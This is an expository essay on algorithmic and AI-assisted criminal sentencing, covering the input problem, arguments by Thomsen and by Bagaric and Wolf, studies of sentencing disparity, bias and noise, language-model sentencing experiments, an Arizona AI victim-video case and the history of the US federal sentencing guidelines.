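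This objection seems hasty, because a fair judge would also treat identical cases identically, and a prediction of rearrest is not a claim about what the law means. The objection is stronger against a system that turns a score directly into a sentence. Pruss accepts that the degree of formalism in practice depends on how much the score influences the judge.

Pruss's argument about the purpose of punishment is stronger. A trial determines whether the defendant committed a crime, and the sentencing hearing determines what the punishment should be. A risk score adds a prediction of whether the police will arrest this person again, which can affect the punishment for the present crime. Some of the facts behind the score, such as age or employment, have nothing to do with past criminal conduct. Pruss argues that a court that bases a sentence on them assumes that punishment exists to control crime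 rather than to give offenders what they deserve.

Judges considered future danger long before they had software, but the score puts a number on incapacitation and on no other aim of sentencing. If the carer scored 7, the judge would have a figure for risk but none for the breach of trust, the unpaid wages or the repayment. A judge who expects criticism may find a sentence based on that figure easier to defend, whatever the law says about which aim should come first.

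### The input problem

Someone has to enter the facts of the carer's case before a calculator can process it. It is hard to turn those facts into categories an algorithm can read without deciding part of the case. Mathis Schwarze and Julian Roberts raise this difficulty, the input problem, as an obstacle to automated sentencing. They argue that software should supplement sentencing judges, not replace them.

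The invented rules for the carer's case gave 21 months, which the guilty plea reduced by a third to 14. Suppose that a fuller version of the rules adds 6 months for breach of trust and subtracts 3 for remorse before it applies the reduction for the plea:

sentence in months = ⅔ × (21 + 6 × breach of trust − 3 × remorse)

Here "breach of trust" and "remorse" each equal 1 if the person filling in the form answers yes and 0 if they answer no.

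| Breach of trust? | Remorse? | Before the plea | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 18 months | 12 months |
| No | No | 21 months | 14 months |
| Yes | Yes | 24 months | 16 months |
| Yes | No | 27 months | 18 months |

The program calculates correctly in every row. Whoever fills in the form decides whether the carer gets 12 months, 18 or something in between.

Whether the carer showed remorse is a matter of interpretation. Suppose the carer, who pleaded guilty and repaid 4,000, also wrote a letter of apology. If the repayments began a week after the police called, they could be a sign of shame or of sensible legal advice, and the person filling in the form has to decide which. The rules already subtract 3 months for the repayment, so if it is also the main evidence of remorse, answering "yes" rewards the same conduct twice.

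Breach of trust seems easier to judge because the employer handed over a bank card. It would be harder to judge if the carer had taken cash from a drawer that any visitor could open, but the form would still require an answer. The unpaid wages complicate both versions because the employer had broken an agreement too. The person answering also has to know what the 20-month starting point covers. If the designers chose it with thefts from employers in mind, adding 6 months would punish the breach of trust twice.

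A more detailed form would only partly solve the problem. The designers could replace each yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 5 and add a box for unpaid wages, but somebody would still have to choose between a 2 and a 4. The designers can also only add boxes for circumstances they have thought of.

Some inputs, such as the weight of a drug or a date of birth, involve very little judgment. Most of the known inputs to the Malaysian program are of this type, so it avoids much of the input problem, but only by leaving out most of what lawyers argue about at a sentencing hearing. Its designers made a judgment about remorse when they left it out of the formula, and that judgment applies to every defendant.

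### Could a person code the facts and a machine weigh them?

The input problem shows that sentencing software needs human judgment at some point, but not that a judge has to choose the sentence. A judge could hear both sides, including the offender, who has a right to speak and may mention things that no form covers. The judge could then decide, for example, that there was a breach of trust and no remorse, and enter those answers. If the program returned 18 months, that would be the sentence. Courts already divide decisions in a similar way when a jury decides guilt and has no say in the punishment.

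Research from England and Wales gives this proposal some support. In a 2013 study cited by du Bois-Pedain, Pina-Sanchez and Linacre compared sentences for assault, burglary and robbery, and found only tiny discrepancies after allowing for nine common aggravating and mitigating factors. If courts weigh the common factors in much the same way, a formula could probably imitate them. But the sentencing judges recorded the factors themselves on survey forms, so we cannot tell from the data whether a judge found remorse and then reduced the sentence, or settled on a lenient sentence and then ticked the box that justified it.

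The main difficulty with dividing the work is that the judge may choose a sentence first and then fill in the form to obtain it. A judge who knows that a "yes" for breach of trust adds months to the sentence, and believes that 14 months is right for the carer, will be tempted to answer "no". The designers could prevent this by hiding the weights, but the judge would then answer without knowing the consequences for the carer and would never consider whether 18 months was fair. Some people would welcome that, since many courts keep the likely penalty from juries so that it cannot influence the verdict.

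Tata's account suggests a more serious objection. If the importance of the earlier conviction depends on the rest of the story, then a rule that always adds 4 months for it will be wrong in some cases, however carefully the judge fills in the form. The designers could make the addition smaller for an offender under financial pressure, but they would then have to consider other combinations of facts too. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations of answers, and twenty produce more than a million. Designers would have to rely on general rules for most of them, or estimate weights from past cases in which many of the combinations had never occurred. This may not matter much for common offences with a few recurring patterns, but it matters more in unusual cases.

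### Do language models solve the input problem?

Large language models do not need the facts entered in boxes. A court could give one the hearing transcript, the probation officer's report and the carer's letter, and the model could take account of whether the wages stopped before the first withdrawal. That deals with the crudest form of the input problem. Using a language model also weakens Pruss's objection that an algorithm cannot reinterpret a rule, because the carer's lawyer could argue to the model that unpaid wages ought to count and ask for a new answer.

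Someone still has to do the labelling. Whoever writes the account of the theft chooses whether to say the carer "withdrew" the money or "took advantage of" the employer, and may leave out the wages. Judges depend on other people's documents too, but they can question the carer or adjourn the hearing until someone finds the payslips. A court could allow a model to request more information too.

The model also has to decide whether the carer is remorseful, and it may do so without anyone noticing. If it listed the relevant facts, as Chen and colleagues' system does, this decision would be visible and a defence lawyer could dispute an item on the list. A model that is open to every detail can also be influenced by irrelevant ones. In *LLMs on Trial*, some details that should have had no effect changed the sentences.

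If a language model could read a case as perceptively as a good judge, sentencing would still require interpretation, but that would no longer be a reason to require a human judge. The argument for a human judge would have to rest on something else, such as who has the authority to interpret an offender's conduct and answer for the result.

### An invented story: State v. Horcasitas

Misleading details can sway judges too. On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated a prison sentence in *State v. Horcasitas* because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the dead victim. The AI in this case did not recommend a sentence.

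CBS News describes the case in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, who was unarmed, during a road-rage confrontation at a stoplight in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Nine of the victim's relatives and friends spoke at the sentencing in May 2025. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, then played a video in which a likeness of her brother addressed Horcasitas and said that he believed in forgiveness. Wales told Gault (2026) for *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that she wrote the words herself and intended them to sway the judge.

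The video opened with a statement that AI had recreated Pelkey. Judge Todd Lang nevertheless responded as if he had learned something about the real Pelkey. He said "I loved that AI" and described the forgiveness as genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that ten and a half years was the most the judge could impose, because the state had alleged no aggravating factors.

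Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected to the video at the hearing, so the appeal court could intervene only for a fundamental error, which it found. The judges compared the video with photographs of a police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona murder case, *State v. Rose*. Those photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real event, whereas the video presented what Wales imagined her brother would have said as though he were saying it. The court wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice, and that no disclaimer could cure the error. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, notes that the court did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video. The court also upheld the conviction. Prosecutors are appealing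 to the Arizona Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026).

The court was sure that the video had affected the sentence, but could not say exactly how. Prosecutors argued that Lang had not considered the video. A message of forgiveness would seem to call for a shorter sentence, yet Lang imposed more than the prosecution wanted. Perhaps the video made the family's loss more vivid, or perhaps he would have chosen the maximum without it. This is a weakness in a system that relies on judges to respond to whole stories, because neither the judge nor an appeal court may be able to tell which part of a story affected the sentence.

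A calculator with no entry for the victim's family would have given the same sentence with or without the video. If it had included an entry for how badly the death had affected them, though, the person filling it in would have done so just after watching the video. A language model working from a transcript would have received Wales's script along with everything else, and might have treated the words as Pelkey's own.

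The ruling still allows the family to tell its story. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words at the new hearing, where Lang is due to sentence Horcasitas again. Lang would then hear a sister's beliefs about her brother, and Horcasitas's lawyer could respond to them as her opinion.

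## Would algorithms sentence more justly than judges?

In *Horcasitas*, an invented speech influenced a judge who had heard the whole story. Supporters of automated sentencing think that judges often make mistakes and that usually nobody notices. They compare software with real judges, who have heavy caseloads, personal habits and different views about punishment. By that standard, software only has to come closer to the right sentence than judges do.

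### Thomsen's argument for automation

Frej Klem Thomsen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, argues in *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020) that a properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do. He adds that courts have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest, so they should use the program unless something else outweighs that reason.

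Few people who believe in just sentences will deny that getting closer to them is better, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy. One objection is that every case is unique and no program could allow for everything that makes it so. Thomsen replies that a case has endlessly many features, including the victim's favourite breakfast cereal, but hardly any of them matter, and a theory of punishment determines which ones do. If unpaid wages reduce the carer's blame, the designers can include them, and if they don't, the program loses nothing by ignoring them.

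Thomsen also thinks people are bad at weighing many factors at once, because they rely on mental shortcuts and later give reasons that did not really guide them. A program can give each factor its own weight and make one factor's weight depend on another. This partly answers Tata's view that a fact gets its importance from the story around it. But somebody has to specify those connections, and no existing theory of punishment is detailed enough to determine how much an old conviction should count when the offender had gone three months without pay.

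Thomsen rejects machine learning for sentencing. A program can learn to predict rain because weather records show whether it rained. Court records show what sentences judges imposed, but not whether those sentences were just, and Thomsen believes that courts often punish far too much. A program trained on those records would at best repeat the same injustice more consistently. He wants people to write the rules, starting from a theory of punishment. His argument therefore doesn't support the Malaysian system or the Chinese models that predict sentences from past judgments.

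Thomsen also says he cannot imagine a plausible system without substantial judicial involvement. Under his proposal, prosecutors would still choose the charge, and a judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances and enter the answer into the program. But the program's output would ordinarily be the sentence, so the judge would lose the power to decide what sentence the answers warrant.

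Some familiar complaints about algorithms have less force against such a program. The state could publish the formula, while nobody can inspect how a judge reaches a decision. The program would need no more personal data than a judge already uses. Hand-written rules would not copy prejudice from past sentences, though a rule that adds months for a criminal record would still lengthen sentences most for the groups police arrest most often. Thomsen rightly answers that a judge who followed the same rule would produce the same inequality, but a judge with discretion can give less weight to a record that reflects heavy policing, and the program can do so only if its designers thought of it.

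### Bagaric and Wolf's proposal

*Sentencing by Computer* (Bagaric and Wolf, 2018) makes a more practical case, arguing that sentencing suits computers better than most judicial work does. Its aims and relevant factors are well established, and many American jurisdictions already use fixed or presumptive penalties that a court can largely calculate. Bagaric and Wolf expect a well-designed algorithm to be faster, more predictable and more transparent than a judge, and to leave out considerations that discriminate against minorities. Mirko Bagaric, an Australian legal scholar, has also written with Dan Hunter in favour of computerised sentencing.

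They also say, too optimistically, that a sentencing court has no disputes about credibility left to resolve because the facts are already established. The carer's guilty plea establishes the theft, but somebody still has to decide whether to believe that the apology is sincere and that the employer owed three months' wages.

Bagaric and Wolf are most convincing about what courts do now. The United States imprisons nearly 700 people per 100,000, more than five times the average rate in other developed countries. They describe sentencing as the area of law with the widest gap between what the law tries to achieve and what research shows punishment can achieve. They hope that building an algorithm would force lawmakers to reconsider the aims of punishment and use that research. A jurisdiction could do this without a computer, but someone writing a formula has to state how many months each aim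 is worth, which a judge never has to do.

### How much do judges differ?

The case for automation is stronger if offenders' sentences depend heavily on which judge they get. In Slovenia, where the law gives judges wide discretion, researchers ran three workshops for judges in 2018 and three for prosecutors in 2021. The judges' workshops had 96 participants (81 judges and 15 judicial assistants), who averaged 14 years' experience. The prosecutors' workshops had 66. Participants chose sentences for five fictional but realistic cases. The researchers varied one feature of each case, such as the offender's gender, ethnicity or social status, and assigned the versions at random.

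Plesničar, in *The challenges of being imperfect* (2024), reports that gender, ethnicity and social status made no statistically significant difference to the sentences participants proposed. The participants still disagreed widely, and one exclaimed, "This cannot be true!" on seeing the results. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the sentences spread around their average, ranged from 20 to 50 per cent. In the most extreme case, an aggravated assault that caused a death, the proposals ranged from a six-month conditional sentence to six years in prison.

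This is good evidence that the disagreement came from the sentencers, because they all read nearly identical facts. It is probably a poor measure of disparity in real courts, because the participants were volunteers, many were prosecutors, and no appeal court would review their answers. The same research group also analysed 1,473 real cases covering 11 types of offence and found a lot of variation it could not explain. Some of that variation may come from facts the researchers had not recorded.

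Plesničar's interviews suggest that some of the disagreement arises because judges don't know what sentences similar cases received. Slovenia had no collected data on average sentences, and one prosecutor complained that data protection rules kept him from seeing the files of similar cases. A judge remembered having "a lump in my throat" when passing early sentences with nothing to compare them to. That judge now checks a repeat offender's previous sentence and imposes a higher one. A sentencing information system might help such judges a good deal, but it would do less for another judge, who knew that her sentences were unusually lenient and was comfortable with that, although higher courts often increased them.

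Karsai's *Az algoritmikus büntetéskiszabás lehetőségének jogi megfelelőségi vizsgálatáról*, a paper on the legality of algorithmic sentencing, analyses 541 people-smuggling cases that Hungary's Szeged District Court completed in 2022 and 2023. If judges used aggravating and mitigating factors consistently, prison terms should rise with the number of aggravating factors and fall with the number of mitigating ones. The correlation with mitigating factors was −0.133, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so their number accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in sentence length. The correlation with aggravating factors was 0.048, which was not statistically significant.

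Only three of the nine aggravating factors in the files were associated with significantly longer sentences, and two were associated with shorter sentences on average. Three of the seven mitigating factors were associated with significantly shorter sentences, by four months at most. Karsai concludes that the court's practice was inconsistent.

But a simple count gives trivial and grave factors equal weight, and judges may, as Tata suspects, choose the sentence before listing factors in their reasons. The correlations also don't compare one judge with another. They are better evidence that judges' written lists don't explain their sentences than that similar smugglers received different ones. They also create a problem for designers, because a program cannot learn a consistent rule from sentences that don't follow one. Karsai wants experts to set the weights if her team finds no pattern. She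 would use the result only to support the judge, who would still decide the sentence.

The best way to measure differences between judges in real courts is to study a court that assigns cases at random. If one judge hears mostly burglary cases and another mostly shoplifting, their average sentences should differ. Under random assignment, both judges will have about the same mix over several hundred cases, so a lasting gap between their averages must come from the judges. Most published comparisons instead try to match similar cases. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) cites a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases. It also cites research from Massachusetts and California that found large differences. Matching is weaker than random assignment because cases that look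 similar on paper can differ in ways that only the judge saw. Even so, the Nebraska gap is large, and it agrees with the Slovenian experiment, where the facts could not differ.

### Bias and noise

Software that gives the same answer to the same inputs removes disagreement between judges, but its answer can still be wrong. Suppose the just sentence in a case is 10 months, and three judges would impose 8, 12 and 16. Their average is 12 months, which is 2 months too severe. Statisticians call this average error "bias", whether or not prejudice caused it. The spread of the judges' sentences around their own average is "noise", a term that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors popularised for unwanted variation in professional judgment.

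The noise variance is the average of the squared distances from 12. The distances are −4, 0 and 4, so the noise variance is (16 + 0 + 16) / 3 = 10.67. The total error is the average of the squared distances from the just sentence, which are −2, 2 and 6. This comes to (4 + 4 + 36) / 3 = 14.67. The three quantities fit together:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

14.67 = 4 + 10.67

This holds for any set of sentences. Each judge's error is the shared bias plus that judge's own distance from the average. Squaring the sum also produces a term containing their product, but that term averages to zero across the judges because their distances from the average cancel out.

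| Who sets the sentence | Sentences in months | Bias | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 8, 12, 16 | 2 | 10.67 | 14.67 |
| The same judges, moving halfway towards a recommendation of 12 | 10, 12, 14 | 2 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| Software that always gives 12 | 12, 12, 12 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The software removes all of the noise but none of the bias. This is a large improvement, and judges get most of it by moving only halfway towards the software's figure. Researchers can measure noise from the judges' figures alone, but to measure bias they must first decide what the just sentence is, in this case 10 months.

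However, the offender who would have received 8 months now gets 12. The squared error is the same, because the sentence was 2 months below the just one and is now 2 months above it. But many people think punishing someone too much is worse than punishing them too little, and on their view the reform has harmed this offender.

### Language models as judges

Recent experiments with language models have tended to find little noise, but it remains unclear how much bias the models have. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the simulated war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges. Posner and Saran note that the judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, much as law students had.

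*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited, describes how they tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it directly to consider sympathy. It then sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture by Posner, describes a further experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges ruled inconsistently and made some mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and correctly.

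Whether this counts in the models' favour depends on the task. An appeal court should ignore a defendant's charm. At sentencing, however, the law often requires the judge to consider the offender's health, background and remorse, so a judge who dismissed everything sympathetic would make a legal error. A model might well consider those facts if the law required it, but Posner and Saran's experiment does not test this. Their findings also come from a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

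Two other studies, neither of which asked for criminal sentences, find that models agree with one another more than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to questions about what is reasonable, and found that the models' answers were tightly clustered while people's varied widely. On 19 questions the models' answers were also systematically higher or lower than people's, but the shift was extreme on only four. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports much more disagreement among people than among models on legal tasks, even when the researchers changed the prompt or used models from different companies.

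Close agreement can make mistakes harder to correct on appeal. When judges make different mistakes, an offender sentenced by a harsh judge has some hope that an appeal court will see the case differently. An appeal would probably not correct a mistake made by both the trial court's model and the appeal court's, and models trained on much of the same text may well share their mistakes.

Models can also respond to details that should not matter, such as a person's name. A model that always gives different answers for two names is consistent but still unfair. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested whether changing a name changed a model's decision. It used a setting that removes nearly all random variation from a model's answers, so most changes should have come from the name. The main test gave invented cases to 11 models. Another test gave GPT-5.2 a set of 300 cases built from real defendants'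 records in a COMPAS dataset, and the results suggested that the invented cases had understated the problem.

The victim may matter as well. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested language models for the virtuous victim effect, in which people think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. The models seemed modestly fairer than people in some respects, but they showed this effect strongly. They also differed from one another, occasionally refused to answer, and gave varying answers when the researchers repeated a test, so language models are not always free of noise. A court could fix a model's settings to get one answer each time, but this would only hide that the model could have given a different answer in the same case.

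None of these studies shows that a model sentences better or worse than a judge. Chen and colleagues and *LLMs on Trial* came closest to testing real sentencing, both using Chinese criminal cases, but Chen and colleagues measured only agreement with the court's sentence. A more useful experiment would give the same full files to a model and several judges, and ask experienced lawyers to assess the sentences and reasons without knowing who wrote them. Such studies are hard to find. The results would still depend on the assessors' own views about punishment.

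### Which errors are worse?

The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg thinks this dependence is a serious problem. He criticizes a non-binding tool proposed by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao, which would show judges the sentence that they and their colleagues would typically impose in a similar case. Chiao expects the tool to bring sentences closer to the average. Ryberg accepts this prediction for the sake of argument, but asks why it would be an improvement if the average sentence is too severe.

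Suppose that the just sentence in the earlier example is 6 months rather than 10. The judges' sentences of 8, 12 and 16 months are then too long by 2, 6 and 10 months. If everyone gets 12 months instead, one offender serves 4 months less and another serves 4 months more, but the average excess is still 6 months. Ryberg sees no clear reason to prefer the uniform sentence.

Mean squared error, by contrast, falls from 46.67 to 36, because squaring makes each additional month of error count for more than the one before. Whether each additional month should count for more is a moral question. Ryberg says that he knows of nobody who has defended the view that each extra day becomes worse the more a person has already been over-punished. Thomsen says that many theories include something like it, and cites the political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström. The answer isn't obvious, because a tenth excess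 month adds to the damage that a long absence does to a family, but the offender may already have lost a job and a home in the first month.

Ryberg considers the reply that unequal sentences are unjust in themselves, whatever the right level is. He agrees this is attractive but doubts that anyone can say how much equality matters. If equality always came first, a court that had given one petty thief 20 years would have to give the next one 20 years too. If the correct level always came first, moving the average sentence slightly closer to the just one would justify any amount of disparity. The two have to be weighed against each other, and nobody has explained how.

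This reply works better than Ryberg allows in the simplest case, where a tool narrows the spread of sentences without changing the average or the total excess. Giving equality any weight then favours the tool. His objection is much stronger when a tool also changes the average, as most real ones probably would. A court might then have to choose between sentences that are slightly less severe on average and ones that are more equal.

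The difficulty affects advisory tools as much as automated ones. If the carer's judge would have imposed 9 months but imposes 12 after seeing a recommendation of 14, we need to know roughly what the carer deserves before we can call the change an improvement. Chiao has argued that the fair comparison is with present practice, not with an ideal that no court has reached. Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar answer, in their chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, that one cannot recognise an improvement without knowing what it is supposed to move towards. But assessing the judge's original 9 months also requires knowing what the carer deserves, so the difficulty gives no reason to think that judges do better without software.

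Thomsen has a proposal for dealing with the disagreement. A designer who is unsure which theory of punishment is true could give each one a probability and combine their recommendations. In his example, the designer gives three theories probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 per cent, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 = 101.25 days

Averaging the sentences that different theories recommend avoids relying only on the most likely theory, which would be reckless if the chosen sentence were monstrous under a rival theory with a 45 per cent chance of being true. But the result depends on how errors are scored. The average is the best choice if errors count by their squares, so Thomsen is mistaken in saying that it assumes every theory counts errors linearly and equally. If errors count linearly, the best choice is 135 days, because a move in either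 direction adds more expected error than it removes. If each day of excess punishment counts twice as much as a day too few, the best choice is 30 days. The same theories with the same probabilities can therefore support one month, more than three months or four and a half months. Thomsen recognises that a proper model would need a separate measure of error for each theory, but designers would have to settle those measures before they could produce any sentence.

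### Who would choose the formula?

Even if philosophers agreed on a formula, other people would put it into law. Thomsen considers this the most serious objection to automation. He argues that punishment in many countries has become harsher over several decades, partly because politicians appeal to the punitive views of a poorly informed public, which criminologists call penal populism. Judges have used their discretion to soften some of the effects. A program written in the same political climate would probably be at least as harsh as present law, and no judge could moderate it.

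Sentences would not have to be much harsher to cancel the benefits of consistency. With a just sentence of 10 months, the three judges had a mean squared error of 14.67. Software that always gives 12 months has an error of 4, but if the legislature raised that sentence to 14 months, the error would be 16, which is higher than the judges' error.

Bagaric and Wolf blame mass imprisonment in America largely on the move from judicial discretion to sentencing grids, which set a range of penalties based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. In the federal grid, an offence at level 15 carries 18 to 24 months for a first offender and 41 to 51 months for those with the longest records. They cite a 2012 report by the Pew Center, a research organisation, which found that the average American prison term had grown by 36 per cent since 1990. They note that lawmakers reconsidered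 the aims of sentencing when they introduced the grids, and they hope that computers would prompt lawmakers to do so again, but the earlier changes made sentences much harsher.

Plesničar describes the opposite combination in Slovenia, where judges with wide discretion have punished with surprising restraint, though perhaps with greater disparity between sentences. One country's experience cannot prove that discretion causes leniency, and a legislature that wanted shorter sentences could shorten them nationwide by changing a few numbers in a program. Thomsen still concludes that although automated sentencing is desirable in theory, "it may well be the case that we ought not to try".

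A harsh formula would also do damage as a recommendation, but probably less. Suppose the legislature set the software's figure at 18 months. If the software decided every sentence, the error would be 64. If it only recommended 18 months and the three judges each moved halfway towards that figure, they would impose 13, 15 and 17 months. Their error would be 27.67, still nearly twice what it was without software.

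## What happened when sentencing guidelines stopped binding judges?

A sentencing formula bound federal judges in the United States from 1987 to 2005 and has been only advisory since. The formula is a published table rather than a trained program, but this change is still the closest large test of what happens when judges become free to reject a calculated sentence.

### How the table works

A federal judge needs two numbers to use the guidelines. The offence level, from 1 to 43, measures how serious the crime was. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Offense Conduct* (2025) assigns each offence a base level and adjusts it for features such as the use of a gun. The criminal history category, from I to VI, depends on points for earlier sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) has a row for each level and a column for each category, and each of its 258 boxes gives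 a range of months.

Suppose a man with no record robs a shop without a weapon. Robbery starts at level 20, and the range for that level in category I is 33 to 41 months. If he pleads guilty, he will probably get a reduction. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Acceptance of Responsibility* (2011) takes off two levels for a defendant who clearly accepts responsibility. A defendant at level 16 or above can get a third level off, but only if the prosecutor files a motion stating that his early plea saved the work of preparing for trial. These amounts are the same today. With both reductions, the man's level is 17 and his range is 24 to 30 months.

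| The robber | Level | Category | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleads guilty, with the prosecutor's motion | 17 | I | 24–30 |
| Pleads guilty, without the motion | 18 | I | 27–33 |
| Goes to trial and loses | 20 | I | 33–41 |
| Showed a gun (5 levels more), pleads guilty with the motion | 22 | I | 41–51 |
| Had no gun but has the longest kind of record, pleads guilty with the motion | 17 | VI | 51–63 |

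Congress allowed the top of each range to exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever is greater, so a range that starts at 24 months can end no higher than 30. Each extra level adds about 12 per cent to the sentence, so six levels roughly double it. In a dispute over two levels, the difference is therefore six months for the robber at level 17, but 42 months for a first offender at level 35.

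### Binding rules and the judges who disliked them

Before the guidelines, a federal judge could impose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum and seldom had to explain it. A parole board later decided how much of the sentence the prisoner served. Congress thought sentences depended too much on the judge, and in 1984 it abolished parole for new offenders and created the Sentencing Commission to write guidelines. They took effect on 1 November 1987. A judge had to stay within the guideline range unless the case had some feature the Commission had not adequately considered.

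About 200 district judges soon held the system unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). John Mistretta, who had sold cocaine, argued that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power and had wrongly made judges share in it. The majority held that the Constitution allowed an expert commission that included judges to write rules under Congress's instructions. Justice Scalia dissented because he thought the Commission did nothing but make law. After the ruling, many judges still objected to the sentences they had to impose. Lawrence Irving, a federal judge in San Diego, announced his resignation in 1990 because he could no longer in good conscience impose the sentences that the guidelines and mandatory minimum penalties required.

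Kate Stith, a Yale law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal appeals judge, gave the fullest statement of the judges' complaint in *Fear of Judging* (1998). They describe the older sentencing hearing as a public ritual in which one person could weigh everything known about the offender and passed moral judgment on him face to face. Under the guidelines, the lawyers argued about drug weights, sums of money and the offender's rank in a conspiracy. The judge then announced the calculated sentence, sometimes while calling it unjust. Stith and Cabranes thought the numbers only seemed scientific, because the Commission had no theory of punishment from which to derive them. They also argued that discretion had moved to prosecutors and probation officers, who shaped the facts used in the calculation.

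Their complaint about the hearing would hold even if the guidelines had produced perfectly consistent sentences. But they probably judged the old system too generously. A judge who gave no reasons may have made a considered moral judgment or applied a personal standard sentence for the crime, and the offender could not tell which. Judges also kept some discretion under binding guidelines. They decided whether the robber had accepted responsibility, chose a sentence within the range and sometimes found grounds for going outside it.

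Stith also helped to measure whether the guidelines reduced disagreement between judges. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges in courts that assigned cases more or less at random. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same court differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. From 1988 to 1993, under the binding guidelines, they differed by about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, which was a useful but modest reduction. Comparing averages misses disagreements that cancel out across cases. New mandatory minimums for drug offences also arrived at about the same time as the guidelines, so the guidelines may not account for the whole reduction.

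### *Booker* and the cases that followed

The guidelines stopped binding judges because of the right to a jury. In Freddie Booker's trial, the jury found that he had possessed at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, which with his criminal record gave a range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and Booker received 360 months. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), five justices held that a judge could not raise a binding range based on facts that the jury had not found and the defendant had not admitted.

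A different majority of five, in an opinion by Justice Breyer, chose the remedy and struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding. Judges could go on finding facts, since those facts no longer dictated the sentence, and appeal courts would ask only whether a sentence was reasonable. Justice Stevens, who wrote the first opinion, would have kept the guidelines binding and let juries find the facts.

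*Gall v. United States* (2007) settled how much freedom judges had once the guidelines stopped binding them. Brian Gall had helped sell ecstasy as a student, left the group after seven months and built an honest working life before prosecutors charged him. His range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months' probation. The appeal court said such a large difference required extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected that test and told appeal courts to defer to the sentencing judge. Judges must still calculate the range correctly first and justify a large deviation more strongly than a small one.

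*Kimbrough v. United States* (2007) allowed judges to reject the policy behind a guideline. The drug guideline treated one gram of crack as equal to 100 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio the Sentencing Commission had told Congress was unjustified. Derrick Kimbrough's guideline range was 19 to 22½ years, but it would have been about eight to nine years if all his drugs had been powder. The judge called the ratio disproportionate and imposed 15 years, the lowest sentence the statutes allowed, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Judges had been required to apply the flawed ratio when the guidelines were binding, but after *Kimbrough* they could correct it if they thought it was wrong, so whether a defendant benefited depended on the judge.

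Judges cannot freely ignore the "advisory" guidelines. They must calculate the range and explain any sentence outside it, and an appeal court may presume that a sentence inside it is reasonable. The guidelines are therefore close to a presumptive recommendation, even though the law bars the sentencing judge from presuming that the range is right.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission simplified the procedure in 2025. Judges used to calculate the range, then consider "departures" on grounds listed in the manual, and finally weigh the general factors set by Congress, such as the offender's history and the need for deterrence. Sentencing outside the range because of those general factors is called a variance. The Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that courts had increasingly relied on the general factors. Since 1 November 2025, the manual has had only the first and last steps,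 and most of the listed departures are gone. Reductions for helping prosecutors and for pleading guilty under a fast-track programme remain in other forms.

The change removes some work, but judges still see the guideline range before they consider the individual defendant. Further amendments, due on 1 November 2026, address the type of sentence as well as its length. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026) describes new text, placed before the sentencing table, that sets out which types of sentence the guidelines allow.

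### How often judges stayed within the range

The simplest measure of how closely judges follow the guidelines is the share of sentences that fall within the calculated range. The figures from 2019 onwards come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, and the rounded figures come from its older reports. Federal fiscal years run from October to September.

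| Period | Force of the guidelines | Sentences within range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Binding | 81 |
| 2001 | Binding | 64 |
| October 2003 to June 2004 | Binding, with stricter appeals | 72 |
| First year after *Booker* | Advisory | 62 |
| 2010 | Advisory | 55 |
| 2014 | Advisory | 46 |
| 2019 | Advisory | 51.4 |
| 2022 | Advisory | 41.9 |
| 2025 | Advisory | 51.5 |

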